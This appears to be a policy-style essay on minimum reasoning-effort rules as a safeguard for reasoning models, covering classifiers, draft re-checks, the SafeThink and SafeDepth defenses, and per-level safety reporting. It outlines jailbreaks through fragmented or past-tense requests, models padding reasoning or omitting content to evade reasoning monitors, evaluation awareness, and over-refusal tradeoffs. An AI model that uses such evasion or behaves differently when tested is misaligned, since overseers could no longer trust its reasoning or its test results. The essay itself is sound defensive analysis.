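A provider could apply the same minimum to every request. It could withdraw the lowest settings, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done on some models, although these models can still skip reasoning. A stricter method is to count thinking tokens and block the marker that ends the reasoning until the count reaches the minimum. A universal minimum covers disguised requests because it doesn't depend on telling requests apart. But it adds expense and delay for every user, and the delay can be dangerous. *MortalMATH* (2026) reports that reasoning models often took 10 to 15 seconds to answer messages that mentioned an emergency, such as a failed parachute.

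A triggered floor applies only to requests that seem risky. A small, fast program estimates the risk before the model starts, and the provider's software then sets the effort level:

effective effort = max(requested effort, floor(estimated risk))

In this formula, "floor" is a table that assigns a minimum effort level to each range of risk, and "max" picks the higher of that minimum and the user's choice, so the rule can raise the user's choice but never lower it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not describe such a rule in their developer guides, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on named effort levels.

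Developers could instead train the model to reason longer when it detects risk. *RAPO* (2026) proposes having a second model rate how hard it is to recognize the danger in a request. A direct harmful request gets level 1, and a deeply disguised one gets level 3 or higher. The second model then checks whether the safety reasoning is thorough enough for that level, and if it is, the model being trained receives a reward. That model learns to dismiss an obviously harmful request quickly and to examine a convoluted one at length. It can also revise its estimate of the risk as it reasons, whereas a trigger that runs beforehand assesses the request only once.

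In the last design, the user's setting controls how long the model works on the task, but the provider always runs a short safety check at full strength. This design is the closest to common use, because the classifiers that providers already run on requests and answers work this way. Researchers have also built checks that intervene while the model is reasoning.

### Three requests under a triggered floor

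Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (certainly harmful). The provider sets no minimum for scores below 0.2, medium effort from 0.2 to 0.7, and high effort above 0.7. A user who has selected low effort sends three requests, with the following made-up scores:

| Request | Estimated risk | Minimum | Effective effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a menu | 0.01 | None | Low |
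| Give working instructions for stealing a car | 0.95 | High | High |
| Describe the procedure in a long text that contains a harmful request in fragments | 0.05 | None | Low |

The translation runs at low effort, as the user wanted. The car request runs at high effort but probably gains little, because most models already refuse such direct requests. The fragmented request needs high effort most, but it runs at low effort because the classifier detected only old books and a neutral instruction. In Fu and colleagues' test with 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, gpt-oss-120b responded safely to 12 percent of such fragmented requests at low effort and 63 percent at high effort.

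Part of the problem is that the table defines risk as the likelihood of harm. *RAPO* rates how well the harm is hidden, which is a better guide to how much reasoning a request needs. A provider could adjust its table similarly, setting a modest minimum for openly harmful requests and the highest minimum for requests that are hard to judge. That would save tokens on the car request, but it would not help with the fragments unless the classifier classified them as hard to judge.

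The rule also assumes that more reasoning makes the model safer, which is not true of every model or request. In the hiring tests, for example, a rule that turned on Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning would have made it choose more unlawful questions when a company memo called for them. A provider would have to check that reasoning makes its own model safer on the kinds of request the rule covers.

### The requests a quick check misses

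How much a triggered floor helps with disguised requests depends on how many of them the trigger catches. If it catches a share t, and the model responds safely to a share s_low of these requests at low effort and s_high at high effort, the overall share of safe responses is

t × s_high + (1 − t) × s_low

With Fu and colleagues' figures of 12 and 63 percent, a trigger that catches 90 percent of the fragmented requests raises the safe share to about 58 percent, while one that catches 20 percent raises it to only about 22 percent.

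Even that estimate is probably too optimistic, because the formula treats the trigger's mistakes as unrelated to the model's. Disguises that get past a quick classifier are likely to get past a model at low effort too. Suppose the trigger flags 20 of 100 fragmented requests, including the 12 that the model would have handled safely anyway. Only the other 8 can benefit from high effort, which turns 58 percent of failures (51 of 88) into safe responses. About 5 of the 8 would improve, so the safe share would be about 17 percent instead of 22.

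One reason to expect this overlap is that a model has to put the pieces of a fragmented request together and then notice that the result is harmful. Fu and colleagues suggest that these two tasks compete for a limited reasoning budget, so a model with a small budget may assemble the request without judging whether it is harmful. A classifier designed to be fast has even less room to reason. Fu and colleagues describe varying the effort level as a way to diagnose the failure, not as a defense, since effort may affect a model's style and its use of safety rules as well as its ability to recognize harm.

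A provider might use the model's internal state to decide when to require the minimum. The classifier that Ri and colleagues built could usually predict a refusal at the first thinking token, and running it would take almost no compute. But it predicts what the model will do, which can differ from what the model should do. It would flag requests that the model was about to refuse and miss harmful requests disguised well enough that the model was about to answer them.

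*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes SAFE-PRO, a system that scores the risk of each step in a model's reasoning about text and images, and seeks clarification when the score is high. Harm can still get through if the system misses a dangerous step, if the clarification fails to resolve the danger, or if the system has reached its limit on clarifications. A minimum amount of reasoning triggered by sensitive requests can fail in three corresponding ways. The trigger may miss a request, the model may comply despite the extra reasoning, or the minimum may be too low to finish the check. Raising the minimum can fix only the last of these.

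Extra reasoning also helps less when a model has already noticed the danger. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* describes models that identify a request as highly risky and answer it anyway with a warning. Such models need a different rule for deciding whether to answer.

### Checking again once there is a draft

The most direct remedy for a missed disguise is to repeat the risk check on the drafted answer. A request may arrive in fragments, but a useful answer has to put them together, so the model's own draft would often give the disguise away. The provider could then apply the formula a second time, using the risk of the draft:

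new effort = max(effort already used, floor(risk of the draft))

In the earlier example, the fragmented request scores 0.05 and runs at low effort. The draft contains the complete attack in order, so the classifier might score it at 0.8. The provider's software would then discard the draft and run the request again at high effort. A harmless translation would pass both checks without extra reasoning.

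Discarding the draft is probably better than letting the model continue it. Kim and Kumar gave several models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that when the reasoning itself became harmful, the models tended to give a more harmful final answer instead of recovering. A model that has already planned an attack in detail may use additional thinking tokens to improve the plan.

Checking a draft answer also has limits. It can't help if the answer looks acceptable on its own, like the list of plagiarism methods that o1-preview gave when the request was in the past tense. An attacker can ask for each part of a procedure in a separate conversation and assemble the answers outside the model. The provider also has to withhold the answer until the check is finished, or the user will already have read it.

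Pathmanathan and Huang tested another kind of check on drafts. They had each model write eight answers and chose the one least like what the model would have written before its safety training, because unsafe answers tend to resemble that earlier output. On three sets of harmful prompts, this reduced attack success by an average of 28, 31 and 35 percent of its original value. Choosing at random made almost no difference. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence raised attack success by 46 to 87 percent, so confidence is a bad guide to safety.

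The method has limits as a safeguard for low effort. It needs eight answers and a copy of the model from before safety training, so only the provider or a host could run it. If all eight answers are unsafe, it still picks the best one. Scores fell by about 8 percent on a mathematics test and 11 percent on a general knowledge test.

A provider could also make the model check itself while it reasons. A method called PSR pauses the model after every 32 tokens and prompts it to judge whether the text so far is harmful. If it classifies the text as harmful, PSR deletes those tokens and has the model try again, up to four times. Ri and colleagues tested PSR on four models. On Qwen3-8B, attack success stayed at 86.9 percent. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, it fell from 70.6 to 38.0 percent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2 to 43.5 percent. A model that can't recognize a harmful request may also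 fail to recognize its own harmful draft, so a separate checker seems preferable.

### Whether length is the right requirement

All of these rules require a certain amount of reasoning, but a model can reason at length without considering whether it should answer. The closest published test of a strict token floor is by Ri and colleagues, who forced their models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally have stopped. The models' behavior hardly changed.

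*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. Training models to reason about images and text had made some of them much easier to attack. One set of jailbreaks succeeded 19 percent of the time against a Qwen model and 69 percent of the time against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it.

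The SafeThink defense uses a separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, to score each new step of the reasoning on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is 0 or higher, the reasoning continues unchanged. If it is lower, the software rejects the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", and has the reasoning model write three possible replacements.

The researchers chose the phrase by experiment. GPT-4 read examples of unsafe reasoning and suggested short corrections, and the researchers measured how often each correction led to a safe next step and how much it disturbed the model's normal behavior. Phrases that mentioned safety consistently brought the reasoning above the safety threshold, while phrases that didn't, such as "Wait, think again", failed to do so. Both kinds prompt more thought, so the difference must come from what they direct the model to think about.

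Another comparison also found that extra computation was of little use unless something directed it toward safety. When three models worked without the phrase, the researchers had them write up to 20 versions of the next step and kept the safest, which still did not reach the threshold. With the phrase, two versions were enough.

Attacks succeeded far less often even when SafeThink could intervene only in the first one to three steps, and later interventions added little. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that whether a model refuses or complies is usually settled early in its draft. It also suggests that a safety check could be short if it comes at the start.

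| Defense | Average attack success (%) | Accuracy on visual mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| Reasoning suppressed (ZeroThink) | 31.1 | 54.4 |
| Reasoning shortened (LessThink) | 31.8 | 53.0 |
| Fixed safety phrase at the start (SafePath) | 31.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeThink | 5.3 | 63.5 |

Shortening the reasoning made these models safer, so a minimum token count might have made them less safe. SafeThink did far better than either approach and added less than a second per request. An opening reminder like the fixed phrase is not enough. In one published example, the reasoning begins with the reminder and moves directly to a plan for hiding malicious code in an innocent-looking file.

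These results probably overstate how well SafeThink would work in a product. The researchers picked the phrase using samples from the same four attack collections they used for evaluation, and an attacker who knew about the defense could design prompts against it. They also counted an attack as successful if harmful text appeared in either the reasoning or the answer. Since SafeThink deletes reasoning steps that look harmful, some of the improvement may come directly from these deletions. Stable accuracy in mathematics is weak evidence that the defense leaves harmless requests alone, because a geometry problem would rarely trigger the safety model. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

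*SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same preference for content during training. A scoring model receives a list of the key risks in a request and gives the reasoning half a point for identifying and analyzing all of them and another half point for avoiding harmful detail. A model can't raise its score by writing more unless the extra text covers a risk it had missed.

### Deciding where computation goes

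In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) reach a similar conclusion about a different way of saving computation. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct), and some systems skip layers for tokens that seem easy. This reduces the computation per token but doesn't control how many thinking tokens the model produces, so it is not an effort setting. Both methods, however, raise the question of whether a model keeps its refusals when it uses less computation.

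Existing layer-skipping systems did not preserve the full model's safety. On harmful requests from WildJailbreak, unsafe responses rose from 8.3 percent for the full Llama model to 41.7 percent for a layer-skipping version called FlexiDepth. Li and Harris then restored the skipped layers one at a time and found that some made the responses safer and others made them less safe. A later layer could also change the outcome after the model's internal state showed that it had detected harmful intent, so recognizing harm and refusing depend partly on different computations.

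SafeDepth trains a small program, the router, to decide which layers to run for each token. The router first learns to save computation without making the answers worse. When its choices lead to an unsafe answer, the training procedure changes the choices for one layer at a time, regenerates the whole answer, and narrows the effect to particular tokens. The router then learns the changes that produce a safe and complete answer, including some that skip more computation. Harmless requests serve as a control so that the router doesn't simply learn to refuse.

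| Measure | Full model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, WildJailbreak (%) | 8.3 | 41.7 | 30.2 |
| Unsafe responses, human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench (%) | 9.0 | 55.4 | 25.3 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest (%) | 4.4 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, WildJailbreak (%) | 21.9 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Computation per WildJailbreak response (trillions of operations) | 4.0 | 7.1 | 5.3 |

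The WildJailbreak percentages are consistent with 40 unsafe responses from FlexiDepth and 29 from SafeDepth on a sample of 96 harmful requests, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap on the human-written jailbreaks is much larger, so safety feedback can make a low-compute mode considerably safer. However, SafeDepth was still nearly three times as likely as the full model to give an unsafe response to those jailbreaks.

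The last row shows that a mode designed to save computation can end up using more. On harmful requests, the full model used the least total computation even though it ran every layer, because its responses averaged 123 tokens, compared with 358 for FlexiDepth and 252 for SafeDepth. Refusals tend to be short. On school mathematics problems, where the model should answer, SafeDepth used 30 percent less computation than the full model, and accuracy fell from 70.4 to 66.6 percent.

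SafeDepth suggests that developers could train the low effort setting on the safety of its complete answers instead of forcing it to reason for longer. No one appears to have published an experiment that does this with named effort levels. SafeDepth tested only one fairly small model, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

### Fewer harmful answers, more refusals

Ri and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that interventions of this kind improve a model's judgment. They applied nine interventions to four open-weight models. Three insert safety text while the model reasons, and six retrain the model. None of the 36 combinations led a model to both comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. The table shows two of the interventions closest to the designs above. Each cell gives attack success, then over-refusal, in percent.

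| Model | No intervention | Fixed safety phrase (SafePath) | Trained to match risk (*RAPO*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 34.7 / 35.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 17.7 / 49.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 55.4 / 53.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 44.0 / 67.5 |

The tradeoff between attack success and over-refusal was worse in some cases than in others. *RAPO* reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B by 52 points and raised over-refusal by 29, which many providers would accept. On Phi-4-Reasoning, the safety phrase reduced attack success by 15 points and raised over-refusal by 33. *RAPO* increased both rates on Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. Ri and colleagues had to adapt it to those two models because it relies on the format that Qwen uses, and the adaptation may have contributed to the poor results.

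The inserted text did not make the models weigh requests more carefully either. With the safety phrase, Olmo's drafts changed direction less often, and changes that affected the outcome fell from 0.19 to 0.03 per draft. The phrase seems to have pushed the model toward refusing from the start. Retraining could also make a model that was already fairly cautious more vulnerable to attack. After training on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning from another source, gpt-oss-20b refused far fewer harmless requests, but the success rate of attacks on it rose from 26.5 to 71.7 percent.

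SafeThink was not among the nine interventions, so its results do not contradict these. Unlike SafePath, it intervenes only when a safety model flags a problem, which should spare most harmless requests. Running it on the harmless prompts that Ri and colleagues used could show whether it also spares the borderline ones. A triggered floor needs the same test, because the harmless requests it selects for extra reasoning are the ones that look most dangerous.

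### Reasoning that leaves no tokens

Setting the minimum in thinking tokens assumes that the tokens reflect how much the model reasons, but that link is weakening. The UK AI Security Institute's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee a model were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

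In one of its tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Other researchers found a similar jump on a wider range of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 sets of questions and estimated that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, had a 50% chance of answering questions that take people about three minutes. That figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applied the same tests to Astra and estimated that its figure was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 15 takes more than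 two doublings, which would have taken over two years at the earlier pace. The estimate for Astra is rough because it answered nearly all of the questions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this ability to better general training and to some changes in a model's architecture. Astra reportedly makes limited use of one such change, "recurrent depth", which lets some of the reasoning happen outside the written sequence (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). As with SafeDepth, the amount of computation behind each token can vary, and counting tokens can't detect the difference.

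Silent reasoning could make a minimum unnecessary for some requests. A model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning may also be able to piece together a fragmented request and compare it with a safety rule before it responds. Low effort would then weaken the safeguard less than it did on older models. But solving mathematics problems silently, when the need to work out an answer is clear, doesn't show that a model will check safety rules when a disguised request gives no sign that it should.

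It also becomes easier for a model to meet the minimum without doing the reasoning it is meant to ensure. The model could silently decide to comply, then fill the required 500 tokens with text that doesn't affect the answer, and the provider's records would still show that it had met the minimum. Checks that read the reasoning, including SafeThink's safety model and the scoring models in *RAPO* and *SAVeR²*, have the same problem because they can judge only what the model writes down.

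凤凰网科技 reports that recent models in the institute's tests were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, training that rewards a particular kind of safety reasoning might teach a model to produce the right words.

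A check on the finished answer is less exposed to these problems, because harmful help is only useful if it appears in the answer or in an agent's actions. A provider could test whether a minimum number of reasoning tokens still has any effect on a model such as Astra by running the same disguised requests with several minimums and comparing the rates of attack success and over-refusal. If neither rate changed as the minimum rose, the extra tokens would add cost without improving safety.

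## Safe defaults, locked settings and testing at every level

A provider has to set a default effort level, even if it never overrides the level someone chooses. A cautious default protects operators who don't know that effort might affect refusals, or who never look at the setting. It doesn't stop someone who wants a low level from selecting it.

### Defaults on the Claude models

Anthropic sets the default effort level to high on most Claude models and to medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Requests that don't specify a level use the default. If an operator's requests omit the level, changing only the model name from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also lowers the effort from high to medium. The code still runs, so the operator may not notice that its earlier safety tests used a different level as well as a different model.

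Anthropic advises developers to set the effort level explicitly, which keeps a new default from taking effect unnoticed. Operators who repeat their tests after switching models could add harmful requests and planted instructions to those tests with little extra work.

Anthropic sometimes recommends a lower level than the default. Sonnet 4.6 defaults to high, but the company suggests medium for most applications. Sonnet 5.5 also defaults to high, but the company suggests starting with medium or low for chat. A developer who follows this advice may therefore run a chatbot with less reasoning than a developer who keeps the default.

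A provider needs test results at every effort level to choose a safe default, because the highest level isn't always the safest. Higher effort made gpt-oss-120b much safer on requests scattered through long texts, but turning reasoning on made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to follow an unlawful company policy. The best default for a short-answer chatbot may also be wrong for a tool that reads long documents.

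The benefit of a higher default also depends on how many requests don't specify an effort level. Suppose 1,000 attacks with hidden instructions reach a provider's customers, 600 of them in products that don't specify a level, and that such attacks succeed 10 percent of the time at low effort and 4 percent at medium. Raising the default from low to medium prevents 600 × 0.06 = 36 successes. It doesn't affect the other 400 attacks, because the operators of those products chose the level themselves. Providers can count the requests that don't specify a level, so they could work out this benefit for their own services.

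### Who can lock a setting

On Claude's Enterprise plan, administrators can turn off an effort level for people in a particular role. They can also set the level at which every new chat starts, but users can change it within the chat, so only the first control restricts which levels they can use. A company that worries about hidden instructions in its customers' documents could turn off low effort for the staff who process those documents.

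An administrator who wants to save money could use the same control to remove every level except low. The control also covers only the company's own accounts, so it does not restrict a scammer with a personal subscription.

A provider can also offer a mode in the API and leave it out of the app, as Anthropic does with the option to turn off thinking for Opus 5. That keeps the mode away from casual users but not from an attacker with an API key.

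On Opus 5.5, the API returns an error whenever a request tries to disable thinking. This is better than silently running the request at another level, because the error appears the first time the code runs. When Microsoft's Azure ignored the effort field for gpt-oss, its customers got no sign that anything was wrong. However, users can still get answers without thinking by sending the request to Opus 5. A lock on a new model is fully effective only once the provider retires the older models or locks them too.

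### Warnings, permission and removal

A provider that finds a weak level can warn people about it, require permission to use it, or remove it.

| Measure | Effect on an operator who never considered safety | Effect on a user who wants forbidden help |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Helps if the operator sees it | None |
| Permission | Forces a review before the product can use the level | Blocks anyone without approval |
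| Removal | Prevents the mistake on that model | Forces a move to another level or model |

A warning is the least burdensome safeguard and doesn't restrict any legitimate use. It should give numbers, for example that the model complied with 12 percent of harmful test requests at low effort and 3 percent at medium, so that an operator can decide whether the savings justify the risk. The provider should put the warning where developers choose the effort level, because an operator who copies sample code may never open the safety report.

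Publishing safety test results for each effort level helps operators more than attackers. Most operators can't easily measure a difference of a few percentage points themselves. An attacker could use the results to choose a level, but this helps little because the attacker can send the same request at all five levels in a few minutes.

Requiring permission makes sense for an effort level that is risky in public but useful to some businesses. A company that sorts millions of its own invoices, for example, may want the fastest mode and have no outside users who could abuse it. Anthropic already restricts access in a similar way for a different purpose. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards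 in biology and cybersecurity. A provider could likewise reserve its weakest effort level for vetted operators.

Vetting takes staff time, and small developers may wait longest. A provider could speed it up by giving applicants a set of attacks to run against their own product at the requested level. An operator that only processes its own invoices would pass easily. An approved operator could still offer the weak level to its users, so the permission would need to cover the specific product, not just the company.

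Removing an effort level requires no vetting, but it takes the level away from everyone. It makes most sense when few people would miss the level, or when training has failed to make it safe. If further training can make the model's refusals at that level as good as at the others, the provider has no safety reason to remove it.

### Scoring a model by its weakest setting

Providers can choose sensibly between these measures only if they have tested every level, and readers of a safety report need a way to combine the results. Since a user can pick any level on the menu, the headline attack success rate should be the highest rate at any level that a user can select. If E is the set of selectable levels and p(e) is the attack success rate at level e, then

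reported rate = max p(e), over all e in E

An average can hide a weak level. The table gives invented attack success rates for two models.

| Effort level | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 5 |
| Medium | 3 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 5 |
| Xhigh | 2 | 5 |
| Max | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 5 |
| Worst | 12 | 5 |

Model A looks safer on average and is safer at every level but one. However, a person who wants forbidden help can select that level, where the model complies 12 percent of the time. With n levels, the worst rate can be as much as n times the average, so an average of 4 percent over five levels can include a rate of 20 percent at one of them.

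Some other risks should be judged by the rate at the effort level in use, not by the worst rate. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page usually can't choose the level at which someone else's agent reads it, so an operator that runs Model A at high effort should plan for the 2 percent rate, assuming its users can't change the setting. Providers should therefore publish the result for each level and use the worst one as the headline figure.

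The report should also print the over-refusal rate from the same effort level beside each attack success rate. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones at low effort, and 95 percent and 15 percent at high effort. Combining the worse figure for each measure would describe a model that refuses only 80 percent of harmful requests and 15 percent of harmless ones, which is worse than the real model at either level.

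Reporting the highest of several noisy measurements also makes a model look worse than it is. If the true attack success rate is 5 percent at all five levels and a tester sends 200 different requests at each, the standard error of each measurement is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or about 1.5 points. The highest of five such measurements is on average about 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so the tester would report 6.8 percent on average. With 1,000 requests per level, that falls to 5.8 percent. Testers can remove this bias by retesting the level with the highest measured rate on new requests and reporting the second result.

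### How many test runs this takes

Opus 5.5 has five settings to test, one for each effort level. Haiku 5.5 has eight, because developers can also turn thinking off at low, medium and high effort. Sonnet 5.5 also has eight if you separately count its mode that thinks only between tool calls at those three levels.

Anthropic's standard test of single harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations, and a matching test uses harmless requests. Anthropic doesn't need a new test for each effort level, only more runs of the same one. With 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests per combination, a number chosen only for illustration, the count is as follows:

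| What the tester covers | Settings | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 1 | 4,480 |
| All levels of Opus 5.5 | 5 | 22,400 |
| All settings of Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 35,840 |

Conversations in which the level changes add many more cases to test. Five possible starting levels and five possible ending levels make 25 pairs, 20 of which involve a switch. Covering all of them with the same requests would take 112,000 conversations, even if the switch always came at the same point.

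A tester can save most of this work by screening first. Running a tenth of the requests at all eight settings of Haiku 5.5 takes 3,584 responses. Running the full set at the default and weakest settings then takes another 8,960, which brings the total to 12,544, about a third of the full count. The tester may pick the wrong setting from the small first sample when two are almost equally weak, but that mistake hardly changes the result. Screening is riskier when a weakness affects only one policy area in one language, because the first sample contains only two harmful requests in that area and language.

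A large provider can afford automated tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that it cost $8,708 to run that model at max effort through the firm's Intelligence Index, a set of ten demanding capability tests. Five runs at that price would cost less than $44,000, and the lower effort levels should use fewer tokens.

Attacks by human testers are harder to repeat at every effort level. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours on it and sent more than 6,500 requests. Doing this separately at five levels would take about 370 hours. OpenAI used a method that takes less work in the o1-preview trial. It took the prompts that worked at one level and replayed them at all the others. Replay misses attacks that work only at a level nobody attacked directly, so human testers should divide their time between levels instead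 of spending it all at the default.

The Trajectory Labs test also shows a limit of testing one setting at a time. In four sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1's output with that of a less capable model. Fable 5.1 never saw the target or the overall goal. Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have produced comparable results alone. Still, an attacker can divide a task between effort levels in the same way, in which case even the worst result for a single level would understate the danger.

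Models that recognize tests complicate the comparison further. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, found signs in 41.1 percent of high-effort samples that GPT-6 Astra was aware of being evaluated. If a model recognizes tests more often when it reasons more, and behaves better when it does, high effort will look safer in tests than it is in use. Testers can check for this by reporting test awareness alongside the safety results at each effort level.

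### What published safety results cover

The Fable 5.1 system card reports the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmlessly, but its tables for harmful requests and child safety don't specify an effort level. It does explain that Anthropic combines the results from both modes when users can turn thinking on or off, and reports only results with thinking on when it is always on.

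This rule makes comparisons between models uneven. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer or provider puts before the conversation), Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33 percent of harmful requests and Opus 5 to 3.66 percent. The Fable figure covers only answers with thinking, while the Opus figure also includes answers without it, because developers can turn thinking off in Opus 5. If the two modes have equal weight in the Opus figure, the rate for the less safe mode could be anywhere from 3.66 to 7.32 percent, so Opus 5 with thinking off might be safer or less safe than Fable 5.1.

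When a combined figure is close to zero, the rates in the two modes can't differ much. Opus 5 refused 0.09 percent of harmless requests overall, so if the modes are weighted equally, its rate can't exceed 0.18 percent in either one. Publishing each mode separately would take one more column and no further tests.

The card also shows that the system prompt matters as well as effort. In the Claude app, with Anthropic's system prompt, Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers was 0.47 percent, about an eleventh of its rate without one. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0 to 0.34 percent. A developer who uses the API without such instructions gets the higher rate of harmful answers and can also choose low effort, so a test of the worst setting should combine the two. Any legal duty to test every setting would need to specify whether the system prompt counts as a setting.

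Defaults can also distort comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless answers for that model than for Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal drugs. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Opus 5 to high, so if testers run each model at its default, part of such a gap could come from the effort setting.

An older example shows how much a user's choice of model can affect safety. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT sent each message to either a fast model, gpt-5-main, or a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and users could also switch models themselves. The table shows each model's share of unsafe answers when tested against known jailbreaks, from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

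| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking (%) | gpt-5-main (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| Violence | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 0.5 | 3.3 |

These are two different models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The cause doesn't matter for the worst-setting rule, because an attacker on ChatGPT could aim for the fast model. That model's column was therefore the right measure of the risk.

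OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that gives gpt-5-thinking extra computation in parallel, because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies". That is reasonable if extra computation never makes a model less safe, but the hiring tests and the studies of agents that exploit flaws in their tasks found exceptions. Even a small sample of tests at the pro setting would have checked the assumption.

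Public indexes could apply the worst-setting rule across companies. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five tests and covers harms that almost everyone condemns. Its score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself without separate safety classifiers.

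Artificial Analysis says this imitates how a motivated actor could use each model. Such an actor would also try every effort level, so the index should rank each model by its lowest score at any level. Computing the whole score at each level before taking the lowest would avoid combining refusals from one level with harmless answers from another.

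## The cost and latency objections

If a model must do a minimum amount of reasoning, users pay and wait for reasoning they did not ask for, and most of them mean no harm. The burden depends mainly on how many requests the minimum covers. The added cost can be very small, but the delay is a larger burden, and for some products it rules out applying a minimum to every request.

### What the extra reasoning costs

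The average added cost per request is

added cost = share of requests affected × extra thinking tokens × price per token

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $25 per million output tokens, and thinking tokens count as output. A universal floor that adds 500 tokens to every request therefore costs 500 × $0.000025 = $0.0125 per request. If a trigger applies the same floor to only 2 percent of requests, the average added cost falls to $0.00025 per request. The universal floor would cost $0.005 per request at Sonnet 5.5's prices and $0.025 at Fable 5.1's.

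Low-effort requests are cheap, so even these small amounts can raise an operator's bill substantially. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.0225 on Opus 5, and the universal floor raises that by 56 percent. An operator with a million such requests a day would pay $12,500 more daily and might move to an open-weight model that has no floor. With the triggered floor, the operator would pay $250 more a day.

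Most of that $250 is spent on false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the trigger catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1.9 percent of the harmless ones. It then flags about 2 percent of all requests, and more than 95 percent of the extra reasoning goes to harmless requests. The provider or its customers pay about 28 cents for extra reasoning per harmful request caught. If that reasoning prevents a harmful answer in one of every ten such cases, each prevented answer costs about $2.80.

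The risk check also costs money. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead of its newest screening system at roughly 1 percent of the computation for Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 costs three times as much per token as Opus 5, so if price is proportional to computation, the same system would add about 3 percent on Opus 5.

| Design | Added cost per request | Increase (%) |
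|---|---|---|
| Universal floor of 500 tokens | $0.0125 | 56 |
| Floor triggered on 2% of requests, including the check | $0.0009 | 4 |
| The check alone | $0.0007 | 3 |

When a classifier decides whether to require a minimum level of reasoning, running the classifier costs more than the reasoning it triggers. Cheap classifiers are recent. Anthropic's first version added 23.7 percent to computing costs, which would be about half a cent on this request.

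A badly built triggered floor could also lose its savings by changing the effort setting between requests, which makes Anthropic's saved prompts unusable. In a conversation with 100,000 saved tokens, reusing them with Opus 5 costs $0.05, while saving them again costs $0.625. The difference is 46 times the price of the 500 thinking tokens. If this happened on 2 percent of requests, the average added cost would be $0.0115 per request, almost as much as the universal floor. Providers can avoid this by changing the effort level with a message inside the conversation.

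A provider could also choose not to charge for reasoning it imposes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a partial precedent, in which the company credits customers for the lost savings when a safety classifier moves their conversation to another model.

### What the delay costs

The added delay is the number of extra tokens divided by the speed at which the model generates them. For example, 500 extra tokens take 5 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 10 seconds at 50.

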